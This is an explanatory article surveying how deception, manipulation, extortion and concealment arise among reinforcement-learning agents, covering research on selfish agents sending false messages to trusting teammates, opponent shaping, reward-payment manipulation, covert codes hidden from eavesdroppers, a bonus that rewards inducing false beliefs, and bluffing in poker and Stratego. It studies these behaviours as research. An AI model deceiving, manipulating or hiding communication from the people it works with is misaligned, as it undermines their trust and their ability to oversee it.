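This helped Noukhovitch and colleagues explain an earlier failure, in which selfish agents negotiating over a set of items had not learned to communicate. One of the agents gained nothing from communicating and learned to stay silent. After the researchers changed the game slightly so that both agents could benefit, communication emerged.

### One selfish member in a trusting team

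The listeners in these experiments could adjust to a biased speaker. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested what happens when listeners can't adjust. In their main task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles. An agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited before. Each agent sees only the nearby obstacles and the cells it has covered itself, so the team needs messages to avoid covering the same cells twice. At every step, a network called an encoder turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers. The agents pass these lists to neighbours within range, combine what they receive and choose their moves.

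The experiment had three stages:

1. All six agents trained to maximise the sum of their rewards, which made the game a common-payoff one.
2. The researchers froze five of the agents and trained the sixth on its own reward alone. In one version it could send messages to the others, and in another it could not.
3. The other five resumed training alongside the selfish agent.

As in DIAL, the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in a message would alter the listeners' behaviour, but here it adjusted the sixth agent's messages in whatever way raised that agent's own reward, without any instruction to lie.

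Blumenkamp and Prorok repeated the experiment in two other tasks. In split coverage, all agents start in the left half of the grid, but they earn rewards only for cells in the right half. In path planning, each of 16 agents has to reach its own goal in a small warehouse, where two agents can't occupy the same cell. The table shows the average return per agent.

| Task | Agent | Original team | One turns selfish, without messages | One turns selfish, with messages | After the others retrain |
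|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | selfish | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | others | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | selfish | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | others | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | selfish | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | others | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Without messages, the selfish agent did not benefit from being selfish. In the coverage task, its reward was 45.5, well below the 67.1 of an ordinary team member. With messages, its reward rose to 103.7. Compared with the original team, this was a gain of about 37 for the selfish agent and a loss of 21.5 for each of the other five, a combined loss nearly three times its gain.

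Retraining removed the selfish agent's advantage. In the coverage task, the five cooperative agents recovered about 70% of what they had lost, and the selfish agent ended up with less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating. Blumenkamp and Prorok say that the cooperative agents returned to roughly their original level, which is a fair description of the other two tasks but slightly overstates the recovery in this one.

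The team as a whole recovered much less. The average over all six agents was 67 in the original team, 55 when the selfish agent was exploiting the others, and only 56 after the others had retrained. Retraining protected the other five but did not make up for the work lost when the selfish agent stopped cooperating. The experiment did not test what would happen if both sides kept learning at the same time. The selfish agent might then find new ways to mislead the others.

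### How the messages turned out to be false

The agents' messages are lists of numbers, which aren't obviously true or false, so Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, the interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on tens of thousands of pairs of messages and observations from cooperative agents.

The interpreter decoded new messages from cooperative agents into maps that matched the cells the sender had covered. It decoded the selfish agent's messages into a false coverage map and, in path planning, a false goal.

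Such a mismatch would not normally prove deception, because the selfish agent might have switched to a different code, just as separately trained pairs use different codes. But the five listeners here were frozen, so they kept reading every message in the old code, which the interpreter had learned.

Results from a second interpreter support this reading. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained it to reconstruct each agent's estimate of what the whole team has covered, using what the agent computes after combining the messages it has received. Once the selfish agent started communicating, the other agents' estimates became wrong. This is unusually direct evidence of deception because it shows that the sender's messages were false, that the listeners formed false beliefs, and that the sender clearly gained.

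The selfish agent's advantage from communicating disappeared when the agents no longer competed for the same cells. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the others in the other half, but messages could still cross the wall. The selfish agent learned to cover its own side, and switching its messages on or off did not change any agent's return. Misdirecting the others could not leave it more cells to cover, so training did not reinforce misleading messages.

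The agent was just as selfish as before, so indifference to teammates alone does not make deception profitable. The returns don't measure whether its messages stayed accurate in the divided grid. The messages may well have become less accurate, because an agent that gains nothing from misleading others also has no reason to keep them informed.

The main difference between the frozen agents and the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model is that the listener knows the speaker is biased. B knows this about A, so B discounts A's words when sending supplies. The frozen agents learned to rely on messages while everyone shared a reward, and they kept relying on them after one member's reward changed. A change in rewards after training is therefore more dangerous than the same difference during training, when listeners can still adapt.

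### Shaping what a teammate learns

An agent can also influence how a partner learns. *LOQA (2024)* describes opponent shaping as steering another agent throughout its learning. Despite the name, the "opponent" may be a partner whose rewards only partly conflict with those of the agent doing the shaping.

The method that introduced the idea is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return against the other agent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

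V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the best way for the second agent to behave depends on what the first one does. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, LOLA takes this dependence into account when it calculates how to change θ₁. It can therefore give up some reward now in order to push the other agent towards learning something useful.

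The standard test is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *LOQA*'s version, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. If one agent always defects, the other learns to defect as well, because −2 is better than −3.

Now suppose A plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying B's previous move. B gets −1 per round if it always cooperates, but 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round if it always defects. B therefore learns to cooperate if its discount factor is above one half, which also benefits A. LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, with an average reward of −1.06. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98, which is almost as bad as constant defection.

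A doesn't need to mislead B to achieve this. It changes the real consequences of B's actions, and B learns those consequences correctly.

However, LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as though it could shape the other without being shaped in return. Earlier researchers suspected that this is why LOLA sometimes moves agents away from a stable solution they have already reached.

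### Paying a teammate to change

Agents can influence one another's learning more directly if they can hand out rewards. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviews methods in which each agent learns what to pay the others for. Agent j's reward then becomes

rⱼ = reward from the environment + payments from the other agents

In one study that Chelărescu covers, agents pick apples in the game Harvest. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, so a group that picks them all will soon run out. Giving each other rewards helped the agents learn restraint, and it worked best when each gift was deducted from the giver's own reward.

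Chelărescu argues that letting agents reward each other also makes manipulation possible. A reward from another agent adds to the number that the recipient's learning algorithm is designed to increase, just as an apple does. An agent that could give unlimited rewards might reward the others for exploring very little of the orchard and keep most of the apples for itself.

Whether this is deception depends on whether the payments continue. As long as they do, B gets the reward it has learned to expect, so it holds no false belief about its reward. B's owner, who wanted apples, may still lose out.

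Suppose picking apples is worth 5 to B, and A has paid B 10 every time it stayed away, so B now values staying away at 10. If A then stops paying, B's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0 each time B stays away. B stays away seven more times before the estimate drops below 5, and A has the orchard to itself during those rounds without paying. If A learned to build up the expectation and then break it because doing so gained it those unpaid rounds, A has deceived B.

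This remains a theoretical risk, because Chelărescu's paper is a review and contains no experiments. Several of the studies it covers warn that agents could misuse their influence, but it cites no study in which an agent learned to deceive by paying others. One study does note a related weakness, that agents whose rewards include a penalty for unequal outcomes can be exploited by agents without that penalty. Most of the work Chelărescu reviews assumes that agents are alike, so little of it applies to a group with one dishonest payer.

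### When extortion leads to cooperation

An agent can exploit a partner's ability to learn without paying it or lying to it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, extortion means playing so that the partner's best response is to cooperate on unfair terms. With the payoffs above, A could follow this rule:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
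| Only A defected | 50% |
| Only B defected | 30% |
| Both defected | 0% |

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in about 71% of rounds, and A averages −0.71 per round while B averages −1.57. If B always defects, both end up averaging −2. B is therefore better off cooperating, although A gains three times as much as B does.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this kind of pressure can end in genuine cooperation. Their agents are sequence models, which choose each move from the full record of the game so far. Each game lasts 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against simple agents whose rules are random. It is not told which kind of partner it has, so it must infer the partner's strategy from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

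Agents trained in this way came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues broke the process down to see why:

1. They trained an agent against the random partners only. It learned to recognise each partner's strategy and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its readiness to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
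3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more within a game, and further training strengthened the change.

Two control experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they trained against one another without the random partners. In both cases the agents had no need to adapt during a game, so their partners could not exploit them or push them towards cooperation.

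The agents thus came to cooperate because they were open to exploitation. This works only if each agent can put pressure on the other. The frozen agent in the second step adapted to its partner during each game, but it could not learn across games to resist or push back, and it stayed at a disadvantage. The results come from a game with two players and two moves, so they may not carry over to larger teams in which agents can talk.

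### Why extortion is not deception

Extortion and deception both leave the target worse off than fair cooperation would. A deceiver relies on the target not knowing something, while an extorter relies on the target learning, correctly, that it will do worse by resisting than by giving in. A could show B the table of probabilities above, and B would still do best to cooperate. By contrast, the selfish agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid would lose its advantage if the others could see which cells it had actually covered.

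A practical test is to tell the target the truth and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the target was responding to real incentives, and honest messages would not help it. Fairer treatment would then require different rewards or a partner that can resist.

Real cases can combine extortion and deception. Suppose agent A threatens to defect for the rest of the game unless agent B cooperates, but A would go back to cooperating after one round because a long conflict would reduce its own reward too much. If B gives in because it believes the threat, A has extorted B by deceiving it. The experiments by Weis and colleagues recorded the agents' moves and rewards but not what the extorted agent expected its partner to do next, so they do not rule out this combination.

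## How does a team learn to mislead its opponents?

A team with opponents has to consider everyone who can hear its messages. Suppose a target is equally likely to be at either of two sites, left or right. A scout knows which site is correct and can send one message to a worker on the same team, but an opponent also hears the message. The worker and the opponent then pick sites at the same time, and the team wins if only the worker picks the correct site.

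If the scout stays silent, the worker is right half the time and the opponent is wrong half the time, so the team wins 1/4 of the time. If the scout openly names the right site, the opponent goes there as well and the team never wins.

A vaguer message doesn't help either. Suppose that after hearing it, both listeners believe the target is on the left with probability p, and the opponent goes left with probability q. A worker that goes left wins with probability p(1 − q), and one that goes right wins with probability (1 − p)q. If the opponent sets q = p, both probabilities equal p(1 − p), so the team can't do better than that. The worker can also guarantee p(1 − p) by going left with probability 1 − p, which means usually going to the less likely site. A message that is right 80% of the time therefore gives the team a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of winning. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4,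 no message that both listeners understand equally well can beat silence.

The team needs a message from which the worker learns more than the opponent does. Suppose the scout and the worker secretly toss a coin beforehand. The scout names the true site on heads and the other site on tails. The worker always knows where to go, but the opponent hears "left" equally often whichever site is the true one, so it can only guess, and the team wins half the time. The scout and worker have to toss the coin again every round, because an opponent that later sees where the target was can work out how the coin landed.

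The team doesn't have to agree on the secret in advance. If the scout knows that the target is under a red flag, and only the worker can see which site has the red flag, the scout can announce "red flag" and the team again wins half the time.

Neither message gives the opponent a false belief, which would help the team more. If the scout always named the wrong site, the worker knew to reverse the message, and the opponent took it literally, the team would win every time. But once the opponent also learned to reverse the message, the team would never win. The team's best defence would be to reverse the message at random according to a shared secret, which is the coin code again. At least in this game, an opponent that keeps learning limits the team to concealment.

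### Hiding a destination and hiding a message

Lowe, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of concealment in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, the 2017 paper that introduced MADDPG. In the physical deception task, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary can only watch where they go. The team earns more the closer its nearest member is to the target and less the closer the adversary is. The adversary earns more the closer it gets to the target. Only one agent has to reach the target, so the other is free to stand at the decoy. A larger version of the task has four agents and four landmarks.

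The table shows how often each side came within a small distance of the target. DDPG is the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, and its critics don't take the other agents' actions as input.

| Team's training | Adversary's training | Two landmarks: team | Two landmarks: adversary | Four landmarks: team | Four landmarks: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
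| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

An adversary that went to a random landmark would find the target 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. With two landmarks, the MADDPG adversary found the target more than 50% of the time against the DDPG team. One DDPG agent tended to head straight for the target while the other wandered off, which revealed the target. The MADDPG agents learned to cover both landmarks.

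Covering every landmark is mostly concealment, despite the task's name, and with four landmarks the MADDPG adversary's 28.3% is close to chance. With two landmarks, the figures of 39.2% and 16.4% are below chance, so some adversaries may have gone to the wrong landmark, or they may have hovered between the two, as DDPG agents did in another of the paper's tasks.

How well a team hides its target also depends on the opponents it trained with. Lowe and colleagues gave an agent several policies and picked one at random for each episode, so its opponents had to cope with all of them. Against a team with a single policy, adversaries with several policies stayed at the target for an average of 5.55 frames, compared with 4.25 for adversaries with one. When both sides had several policies, the average was 4.44 frames.

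The second task, covert communication, resembles the coin code. Alice has to send Bob one of two possible messages, and Eve overhears everything. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have. They earn more when Bob reconstructs the message correctly and less when Eve does.

| Alice and Bob's training | Eve's training | Bob correct | Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 96.5% | 52.1% |
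| MADDPG | DDPG | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 92.7% | 67.6% |

When all three agents trained with MADDPG, Eve did barely better than guessing. If Bob's and Eve's errors are independent, Bob was right and Eve wrong in about 46% of rounds, close to the 50% that a perfect code would give. When Alice and Bob trained with DDPG against a MADDPG Eve, the same calculation gives about 23%, slightly worse than if Alice had sent nothing. Alice learned to combine the key with the message without being told how, because Eve could also have read a code that ignored the key.

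Learning such a code is unstable because each improvement by Eve makes the current code less useful, and each new code makes Eve's training out of date. Rewards in this task swung up and down during training, and DDPG often failed to get past this stage. *Mixed Cooperative-competitive Communication Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, van Wijnsberghe and Vanneste, 2021) approached the same problem differently, applying DIAL, which sends the listener's error back to the speaker, to teams whose opponents can overhear them.

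### Deceiving an adversary with a fixed rule

Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, wanted a method for physical deception that would also work for larger teams. Their agents exchange messages and use an attention mechanism to decide how much weight to give each message. The network can therefore handle any number of teammates, but the published results cover only teams of two and three.

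Their adversary follows a script. It looks for the landmark that has a team member closest to it and goes there. The team trains in two stages:

1. The agents first earn a coverage reward for spreading out so that each landmark has one agent near it.
2. Once they do this reliably, the trainer adds a deception reward, which is higher the further the adversary is from the target. The total reward is a weighted sum of the two.

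Agents learn to mislead the adversary more easily if they first learn to cover the landmarks. In preliminary experiments that used the deception reward from the start, the agents did not settle on any sensible behaviour. An agent that moves at random has little effect on where the adversary goes, so it learns little from its reward. Agents that already cover the landmarks need only a small change. The agent assigned to the target learned to stop slightly short of it. If it stands 0.1 away while its teammate stands right on the decoy, the scripted adversary goes to the decoy.

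| Weight on coverage and deception | Adversary picks the target, two agents | Steps with landmarks well covered, two agents | Adversary picks the target, three agents | Steps with landmarks well covered, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 14.5 | 29.2 | 9.3 | 28.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

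The figures are averages per episode, and they vary a lot from run to run. In the two-agent team, moving from the first row to the third reduced both the adversary's correct choices and the coverage by about a quarter. In the last row, coverage fell by half or more, while the adversary's correct choices fell only slightly further. Training failed when the weights were equal.

These agents hide the target and also mislead the adversary, because their positions point it to the wrong landmark. But the trick depends on the adversary following a fixed script. An adversary that could learn would soon notice that the target is the landmark with the agent standing a little way off, just as the opponent in the two-site game would learn to reverse the scout's message. Ghiya and Sycara leave experiments with a learning adversary to future work.

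### Rewarding the false belief itself

In all of these experiments, deception can emerge only as a way of getting a better outcome. Even Ghiya and Sycara's "deception reward" rewards agents for the adversary's distance from the target, regardless of what the adversary believes. A designer can instead reward an agent directly for making others believe something false. This gives the agent feedback long before the game is won or lost, but it also creates a second goal that may conflict with winning.

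In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser designed a reward for deception called Bayesian belief manipulation. They tested it in Rescue the General, a game they created. Its main scenario has four blue players, one green and one red. The blue players know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player has to find the general and shoot him. Green earns points by harvesting trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so a blue player has to judge from behaviour whom it can trust. Players can't send messages, only move and shoot. Red gets +10 if the general dies, −10 if he is rescued and +5 if time runs out.

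The deceiver here is a single player, but it misleads a whole team, and the method would work equally well for each member of a larger deceiving team. Red's bonus depends on how its action would change another player's belief about red's role. Suppose a blue player is watching. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the player is red should be multiplied by

ρ = π_red(a) / [π_red(a)P(red) + π_green(a)P(green) + π_blue(a)P(blue)]

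where π_red(a) is how likely a red player would be to take action a in that situation, as far as the observer can tell, and P(red) is the observer's current belief that the player is red. The bonus is −log ρ. It is positive when the action makes the player look less red and negative when it makes the player look more so.

For example, suppose the observer starts by giving red a 20% chance, green 20% and blue 60%, and the other probabilities are as follows.

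| Action | If red | If green | If blue | ρ | Observer's belief in "red" | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% → 10% | +0.69 |
| Shoot at a player | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.78 | 20% → 56% | −1.02 |

If the observer is already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is 0, so red gains nothing by pretending.

Red can't read these probabilities in the observer's mind, so it has to estimate them. The training works like this:

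1. Every player's policy network has three outputs, one for each role. The trainer can therefore record what a player would have done in the same situation if it had been green or blue.
2. A second network, the deception module, learns to predict the other players' roles and what they would do in each role.
3. The same module learns to predict what the others are predicting about its own player. During training, the trainer can compare this with the predictions they are actually making.
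4. Red's module uses these second-hand predictions to compute ρ for each observer. The trainer adds up the bonuses, scales them so that they make up about a quarter of red's reward, and adds them to the reward from the game.

The researchers discard the deception module after training because they need it only to calculate the bonus. The remaining policy is an ordinary one that has learned behavior that looks innocent.

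### What the bonus achieved in Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without. With the bonus, blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 without it. The margins of error overlap, so this is only suggestive evidence that the bonus affected beliefs.

The researchers also say that blue players' beliefs were worse than if they had seen nothing, because a blue player could score 0.659 just from knowing the size of each team. That baseline looks too high. With one red player, one green and four blue, the same kind of average is about 0.45, so blue players probably still learned something by watching.

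Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. If no game had run out of time, those scores would mean that red won about 14% of games instead of 6%. The improvement appeared only near the end of training, and blue still learned to win, though more slowly.

Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception is either less useful in this scenario than they expected or too hard to discover. The second explanation seems plausible because red almost always lost, so it had few successes to learn from. A disguise also has to last many steps before it leads to a shot at the general.

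Green, however, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its role to survive. If so, rewarding one player for deception gave an otherwise neutral player a reason to deceive too.

### Robots that switch targets

In *Modeling Deception in Multi-Robot Target-Attacker-Defender Game via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team of attackers tries to reach targets while defenders try to stop them, and attackers can switch targets along the way. A learned policy makes the strategic choices, while a separate controller handles each robot's movements. The policy earns rewards for hitting a target, for belief switches and for gaining a better position. The idea is that an attacker can head for one target, draw a defender towards it and then turn to another.

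In simulations with up to three attackers, four defenders and six targets, deception improved the attackers' success rate by more than 70% on average. The researchers also tried the method on real wheeled robots. But the improvement was over attackers that used no deception, so it is stronger evidence that feints help than that they need to be rewarded. Attackers trained only to hit targets might have discovered the same moves, perhaps after much longer training.

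A team can also plan its deception instead of learning it. In *Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game* (Li, 2020), several defenders simulate the next k steps of a game and choose actions that will mislead an attacker who is trying to guess the true set-up. The defenders don't have to discover a useful feint by chance, but they need a good model of how the attacker forms its guesses.

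### Why poker players bluff without a bonus

Kuhn poker, a tiny card game devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, shows that bluffing can be the best strategy even when only winning counts. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. In the simplest equilibrium, the first player always checks (doesn't bet). The second player can then check too, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If the second player bets, the first player must match the bet or fold.

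When the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling costs one chip and wins the three already in the pot if the second player is bluffing with the jack. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling gains 3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1 chips on average compared with folding, which is zero when b = 1/4. The first player should always call with the queen if the second player bluffs more often than that, and always fold it if the second player bluffs less often.

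The second player always bets with a king, so it must also bet with a jack a third of the time for a quarter of its bets against a queen to be bluffs. The first player calls with a queen a third of the time, which makes bluffing with a jack no better or worse than giving up.

A deception bonus would add nothing useful here. If the second player earned an extra half chip for every bluff, an opponent that adapted would call with two-thirds of its queens, and bluffing would again be no better than giving up. The second player would still bluff with a third of its jacks and win the same number of chips as before. With a bonus of more than one chip, it would bluff with every jack even though every queen called, and lose two chips each time instead of the one it would lose by giving up.

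The best rate of bluffing depends on how the opponent responds, and that response depends on the rate of bluffing. Learning algorithms can therefore cycle through strategies without settling on one. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), one of the researchers behind a recent program for the board game Stratego explains that the more common bluffs become, the more the opponent expects them, "and the less each bluff is worth".

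### Bluffing at scale in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other side's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so a player can advance a weak piece as though it were strong. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, far too many for the methods that solved poker.

DeepMind (2022) described Stratego as a game of bluff and information gathering when it presented its program DeepNash. Guinness writes in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that DeepNash could bluff and judge when to give up a piece to keep others hidden. Its developers cautioned that words such as "bluff" might imply mental states that it could not have, though a definition based on behaviour doesn't require any. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in demonstrations at the 2023 world championship, but most of the highest-ranked players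 it faced beat it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against players at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

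Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, with rewards for the result of the game and no bonus for deception. Early in training, an extra term kept its choices fairly random while it made large changes to its policy. The algorithm gradually reduced both the randomness and the size of the changes, which damped the circular learning that bluffing can cause. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the program became predictable and often easy to exploit.

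Players who studied the system's games said that its moves revealed little about its pieces. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider much too risky. These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that the system developed its own bluffs by training on results instead of copying human ones.

Sokota and colleagues also provide evidence that a program can bluff without a separate, built-in model of its opponent's beliefs like the one in Rescue the General. Their full program looks ahead before each move, using a network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers first tested the policy without that network or any looking ahead in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side and more bluffing. It still won matches against three of the four top-ranked players, by 29 wins to 17, 36 to 12 and 26 to 21. The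 policy may have learned something equivalent to a belief model internally.

More practice may help explain why deception emerged in Ataraxos but not in Rescue the General. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps of play, about 4,000 times as many as each Rescue the General run. Red also had to learn against four blue players who usually won, whereas a program playing itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. A deception bonus looks most useful when researchers can't afford enough practice, but it may also teach an agent to deceive when deception doesn't help it win.

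Another result supports the view that rewards for winning are enough for strong play with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as rewards. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The win rates don't show how much of its success came from misleading them.

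The closest team example is *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord". The peasants can't talk, and the landlord sees every card they play, so each play informs both partner and opponent, like the scout's message. But each peasant also sees its own hand, so it can learn more from its partner's play than the landlord can, just as "red flag" helps only someone who can see the flag. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for this game too, with each peasant choosing its own moves. Averaged over both roles, it beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.199 points per deal. This score doesn't separate good card play from concealment, so it's unclear how much the peasants had learned to tell each other without telling the landlord.

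## How can a team cooperate when it does not know who its members are?

In *dou dizhu*, each peasant knows that the other peasant is on its side. But in a partly hacked computer network, the uncompromised machines need data from the others and don't know for certain which ones the attacker controls. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out what a team can achieve in this situation.

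In their model, players are randomly divided into two teams with opposite interests. Each player in the loyal majority knows only which team it is on, while the adversaries know everyone's team. Depending on the game, players may be unable to talk, may talk only in public, or may also send private messages. Every message carries its sender's name. Other players can see that two players are exchanging private messages but can't read them.

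### Loyal and disloyal selves

Carminati and colleagues model each player as two selves, one that acts when the player is loyal and one that acts when the player is an adversary. Both selves act under the same name, so the other players see each action but not which self took it. This turns the hidden-role game into a game between two known teams, one of loyal selves and one of adversarial selves. The adversarial selves may decide separately, or a single controller may decide for all of them, as a hacker does for machines they have taken over.

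The value of the game to the loyal team is

V = max over x of (min over y of u(x, y))

where x is the loyal selves' joint policy, y is the disloyal selves' joint policy and u is the loyal team's expected payoff. A hidden-role equilibrium is a joint policy x that achieves V, or comes as close to it as one likes. The order matters here. The loyal team commits to x first, and the adversaries respond knowing x.

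If the adversaries had to commit to a policy before the loyal players did, roles would not stay hidden. The loyal players could choose a long random password and all broadcast it at the same moment in the first round. The adversaries would give themselves away because their policy was fixed before the password was chosen. Carminati and colleagues prove that, with private messages, the loyal team does as well under this order as it would if roles were public. An adversary can pose as loyal only if it knows how loyal players behave. Assuming it has this knowledge seems reasonable for software, since an attacker who takes over a machine can usually read its program.

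The loyal players also cannot share a secret before the game, the way the scout and the worker did with their coin, because nobody knows yet who will be loyal.

Nash equilibrium is too weak for these games because it only rules out gains by one player acting alone. Loyal players can be stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as one where teammates each toss a coin when they would do better to agree on the same action. Two adversaries might also gain nothing by changing their strategies separately but a great deal by changing them together, so a Nash equilibrium can make a loyal team's plan look safer than it is.

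### What a trusted mediator would do

Suppose everyone knows that one player, the mediator, is loyal. The team can then repeat three steps at every turn:

1. Each loyal player privately reports what it has observed to the mediator.
2. The mediator privately recommends an action to every player, including the adversaries, because it may not know who they are.
3. The loyal players do what the mediator recommends, and the adversaries do what they like.

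The loyal team loses nothing by limiting itself to this pattern. If a more elaborate messaging scheme works, the mediator can simulate it by playing everyone's part using the reports it receives, then passing on the actions that the simulated players choose. Any lie that works against the mediator would also have worked against the original scheme.

To avoid exposure, an adversary that lies to the mediator must send a report that some loyal player could have sent. This limits the useful lies, so there is no need to search through every language the players might invent. The problem becomes a two-player game between the mediator and a single controller of the adversaries, which standard methods can solve. If the original game has H possible histories and k adversaries, the new one has at most H^(k+1) positions.

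Real teams rarely have a mediator whom every player can trust. Cryptographers have shown that the players can replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, which splits its memory into shares, as long as more than half of them are loyal. A simple scheme for three players hides a number as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each player one point on the line. Any two players can draw the line and find the number, but one player alone learns nothing about it. The full protocol also protects against false shares and lets the players calculate jointly with the shares, so that each learns only its own recommendation. The chance of a failure or a leak shrinks exponentially as the players increase the protocol's security parameter.

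With a fixed number of players, this gives an exact solution in polynomial time if the players have private messages, the adversaries are a strict minority, and one controller coordinates the adversaries. The table shows how hard it is to compute the value when the adversaries are still a minority but another condition fails.

| Adversaries | No messages | Public messages only | Private messages |
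|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | NP-complete | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Separate decisions | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think Σ₂ᴾ-hard problems are even harder. Separate adversaries make the problem difficult even if they all start with the same information, because loyal players can send them different private messages, and the adversaries cannot share what they received without others noticing that they are in contact. It is an open problem whether an efficient method exists when the adversaries have one controller but are not a minority.

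Public messages are the case most relevant to people around a table, and this case is poorly understood. Carminati and colleagues could not say whether the value is computable in finite time. Computers can often avoid the problem by using public-key cryptography to create private channels, provided the adversary lacks the computing power to break the encryption.

### Matching pennies with one adversary

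Five players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One of them, picked at random, is an adversary, and the loyal team wins only if all five choices match.

Without messages, the loyal players can do no better than toss coins. All four choose the same number with probability 1/8, and the adversary matches them half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/16. Public messages don't help, because the adversary hears them too. It can pose as loyal until the messages end, then choose whichever number the others are less likely to agree on.

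With private messages, the value rises to 1/6. The mediator picks at random from 12 strings of five binary digits: two in which all the digits are the same and ten in which exactly one differs. It then tells each player one digit of the string. If the adversary's digit is 0, six equally likely strings are consistent with it.

| Digits of the four loyal players | Strings | If the adversary plays 0 | If the adversary plays 1 |
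|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | team wins | team loses |
| All 1 | 1 | team loses | team wins |
| Three 0s and one 1 | 4 | team loses | team loses |

The team wins in one case out of six whatever the adversary does. In the second row, the mediator has correctly guessed who the adversary is and relies on the adversary to disobey.

No mediator can help the team win more than 1/6 of the time against an adversary that obeys 1/6 of the time and otherwise disobeys. If the mediator recommends the same digit to everyone, the team wins only when the adversary obeys, which happens 1/6 of the time. If the mediator recommends a different digit to one player, the team wins only when that player is the adversary and disobeys, which has probability 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6.

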